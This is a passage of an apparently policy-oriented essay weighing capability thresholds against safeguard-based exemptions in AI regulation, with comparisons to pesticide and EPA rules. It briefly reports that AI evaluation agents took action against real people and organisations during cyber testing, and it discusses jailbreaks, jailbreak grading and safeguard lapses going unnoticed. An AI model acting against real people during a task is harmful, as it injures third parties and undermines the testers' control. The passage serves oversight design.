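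A new dispute is about how often regulators should review approved substances. The Commission has proposed approving many pesticides without a time limit, and presents this as a response to delays in the renewal system. PAN Europe objects that the Commission has not shown that periodic reviews cause the delays, or assessed the effects of ending those reviews. If the Commission is right, part of the burden comes from reviewing substances and would also exist under a risk-based law.

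These totals don't show whether farmers could have used the banned substances safely, as critics mainly claim. Testing that claim would mean estimating how much harm the substances the EU refused *because of* the cut-off criteria would have done with precautions in place. The totals do suggest that slow enforcement and an exception for near-zero exposure can leave a strict hazard rule less sweeping than its critics feared.

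Developers of well-protected AI models could fairly make the same criticism of a hazard threshold that banned release. The criticism is much weaker against a threshold that only requires tests, reports and audits. An AI law could also copy the closed-system exception, for instance for models that run only on an isolated network, have no customers and are strongly protected against theft.

### When nearly every model crosses the line

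The last argument for counting safeguards is that a threshold based on capability alone may become less useful over time. AISI observes that the cost of building a system with any given ability has fallen quickly, and open models trail closed ones by only months. Within a few years, dozens of ordinary models might therefore cross a threshold that only the leading ones cross today, and crossing it would no longer show which models to worry about. ARI wants to regulate only a handful of developers at first, but it expects the number to grow and doubts that government examiners could keep up.

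AISI's experience shows how easily examiners become the bottleneck. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents took action against real people and organisations. It could resume most testing only around the start of October.

A hazard threshold can be in the right place even if every model crosses it. A law that requires brakes on every car isn't defective because it fails to sort cars into groups. Legislators could add higher tiers, each with its own duties, instead of raising the threshold and exempting older models that are still dangerous.

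Safeguards would be a sensible way to set priorities among the covered models. An examiner with time for ten inspections should probably begin with capable models whose filters are easy to defeat. The argument for counting safeguards supports letting them affect how much attention a developer gets, but it doesn't justify ignoring what a well-protected model could do if its protection failed.

### Covering by capability and releasing on safeguards

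Under the first compromise, a model's capability determines whether the rules cover it, and its safeguards determine whether it can be released. The sequence is similar in OpenAI's framework and in the Frontier Model Forum's account of company practice. To turn it into law, legislators would have someone outside the company judge whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

ARI's plan shows how that might work, although it would begin with a stand-in for capability. It would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year, then switch to a capability test once the regulator had a workable one. Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. Accredited private firms could later take over much of the first check, while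 the government would keep the second. Two firms would check each kind of risk, and the government would eventually assign one of them so that a developer could not choose both.

If a safeguard lapses under this arrangement, the model stays covered and the developer is already required to report the incident. ARI would halt further development or deployment while there is a dispute over whether a mitigation is adequate. In an emergency, officials could order a halt immediately, but the order would end after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

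This compromise still burdens careful developers, though a clear path to release lightens the burden. The rule about disputes could be a larger problem. If any narrow weakness in a filter could start a dispute, suspensions like Fable 5's could become routine, so a law would have to limit who can open one, how serious the weakness must be and how long the halt can last. Even with those gaps, the compromise needs the least new science, because coverage can begin before anyone agrees how to grade a safeguard.

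### Credit for tested and binding safeguards

Under the second compromise, safeguards could exempt a model from coverage only if independent testers had attacked them and the law required the developer to keep them running. Safeguards that were only planned would not count. A model exempted this way would be the AI equivalent of a synthetic minor source. This compromise gives developers the strongest reward for protecting their models.

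A public body such as AISI, or testers it approved, would have to verify the safeguards, but they don't yet have a common standard to apply. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how much stronger they should become as models improve. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard, built from defences some developers already use, that could be a starting point.

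The Frontier Model Forum has also drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The scale's four measures resemble those that Anthropic proposed in June. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft until then. Because the most important measure compares a jailbreak with existing tools, the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than it does today. This is acceptable for deciding what to repair first, but it is a problem for a legal threshold, which should not change over time.

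A developer exempted because of its safeguards would be covered again if one lapsed, but someone would first have to notice the lapse. If testers come back every six months and a new jailbreak is equally likely to appear at any time, it will go unnoticed for three months on average unless someone reports it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. An exempt developer would also lack the reporting systems and audit records that coverage would have made it build, at the time the regulator needed them. A model near the break-even point could move in and out of coverage with every jailbreak and patch.

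The original objection also remains. To prevent abuse of the exemption, a regulator must watch the developer almost as closely as if the law covered it. A mistaken test also does more harm under this compromise than under the other two, because it removes the model from the regulator's view.

### Lighter duties where safeguards are proven

The third compromise covers every model above a simple threshold but requires less of developers whose safeguards are proven. The EPA already does something similar for chemical plants with sturdy buildings.

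Koessler and colleagues describe a structure, used in many industries, that would fit here. Regulators set two limits on risk. An activity cannot go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit. An activity whose risk falls between the two can go ahead if the operator takes specified measures, such as reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Below the lower limit, the operator needs no further measures, though an AI developer would remain registered and open to inspection.

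Which duties a regulator relaxes matters more than how many bands it sets. An AI regulator could let a well-protected developer file shorter reports or have full audits less often. It should still require the developer to protect the model's weights. It should also keep the duties most likely to reveal a failure, just as workers who wear earplugs still have hearing tests. These duties are incident reporting, access for outside testers and capability tests with safeguards off.

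The same testers would verify the safeguards as under the second compromise, and they would still have no agreed standard, but a mistake would do less harm. A developer that wrongly passed would have too few audits for a while but would still have to report jailbreaks. When a safeguard lapsed, the developer would return to full duties by a fixed date, and the regulator would already have the developer's records and know whom to contact.

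The remaining objection is that a threshold low enough to cover every dangerous model will also cover many harmless ones, whose developers have no safeguards to prove because they don't need any. A low score on a capability test could put these models in the lightest band, but their developers would still have to pay for the test. Legislators could reduce that cost by using cheap screening tests first and requiring expert attacks only on models that score high. Otherwise, a small company with an unusually dangerous model might struggle to afford the process, and that is the developer a regulator would least want to miss.
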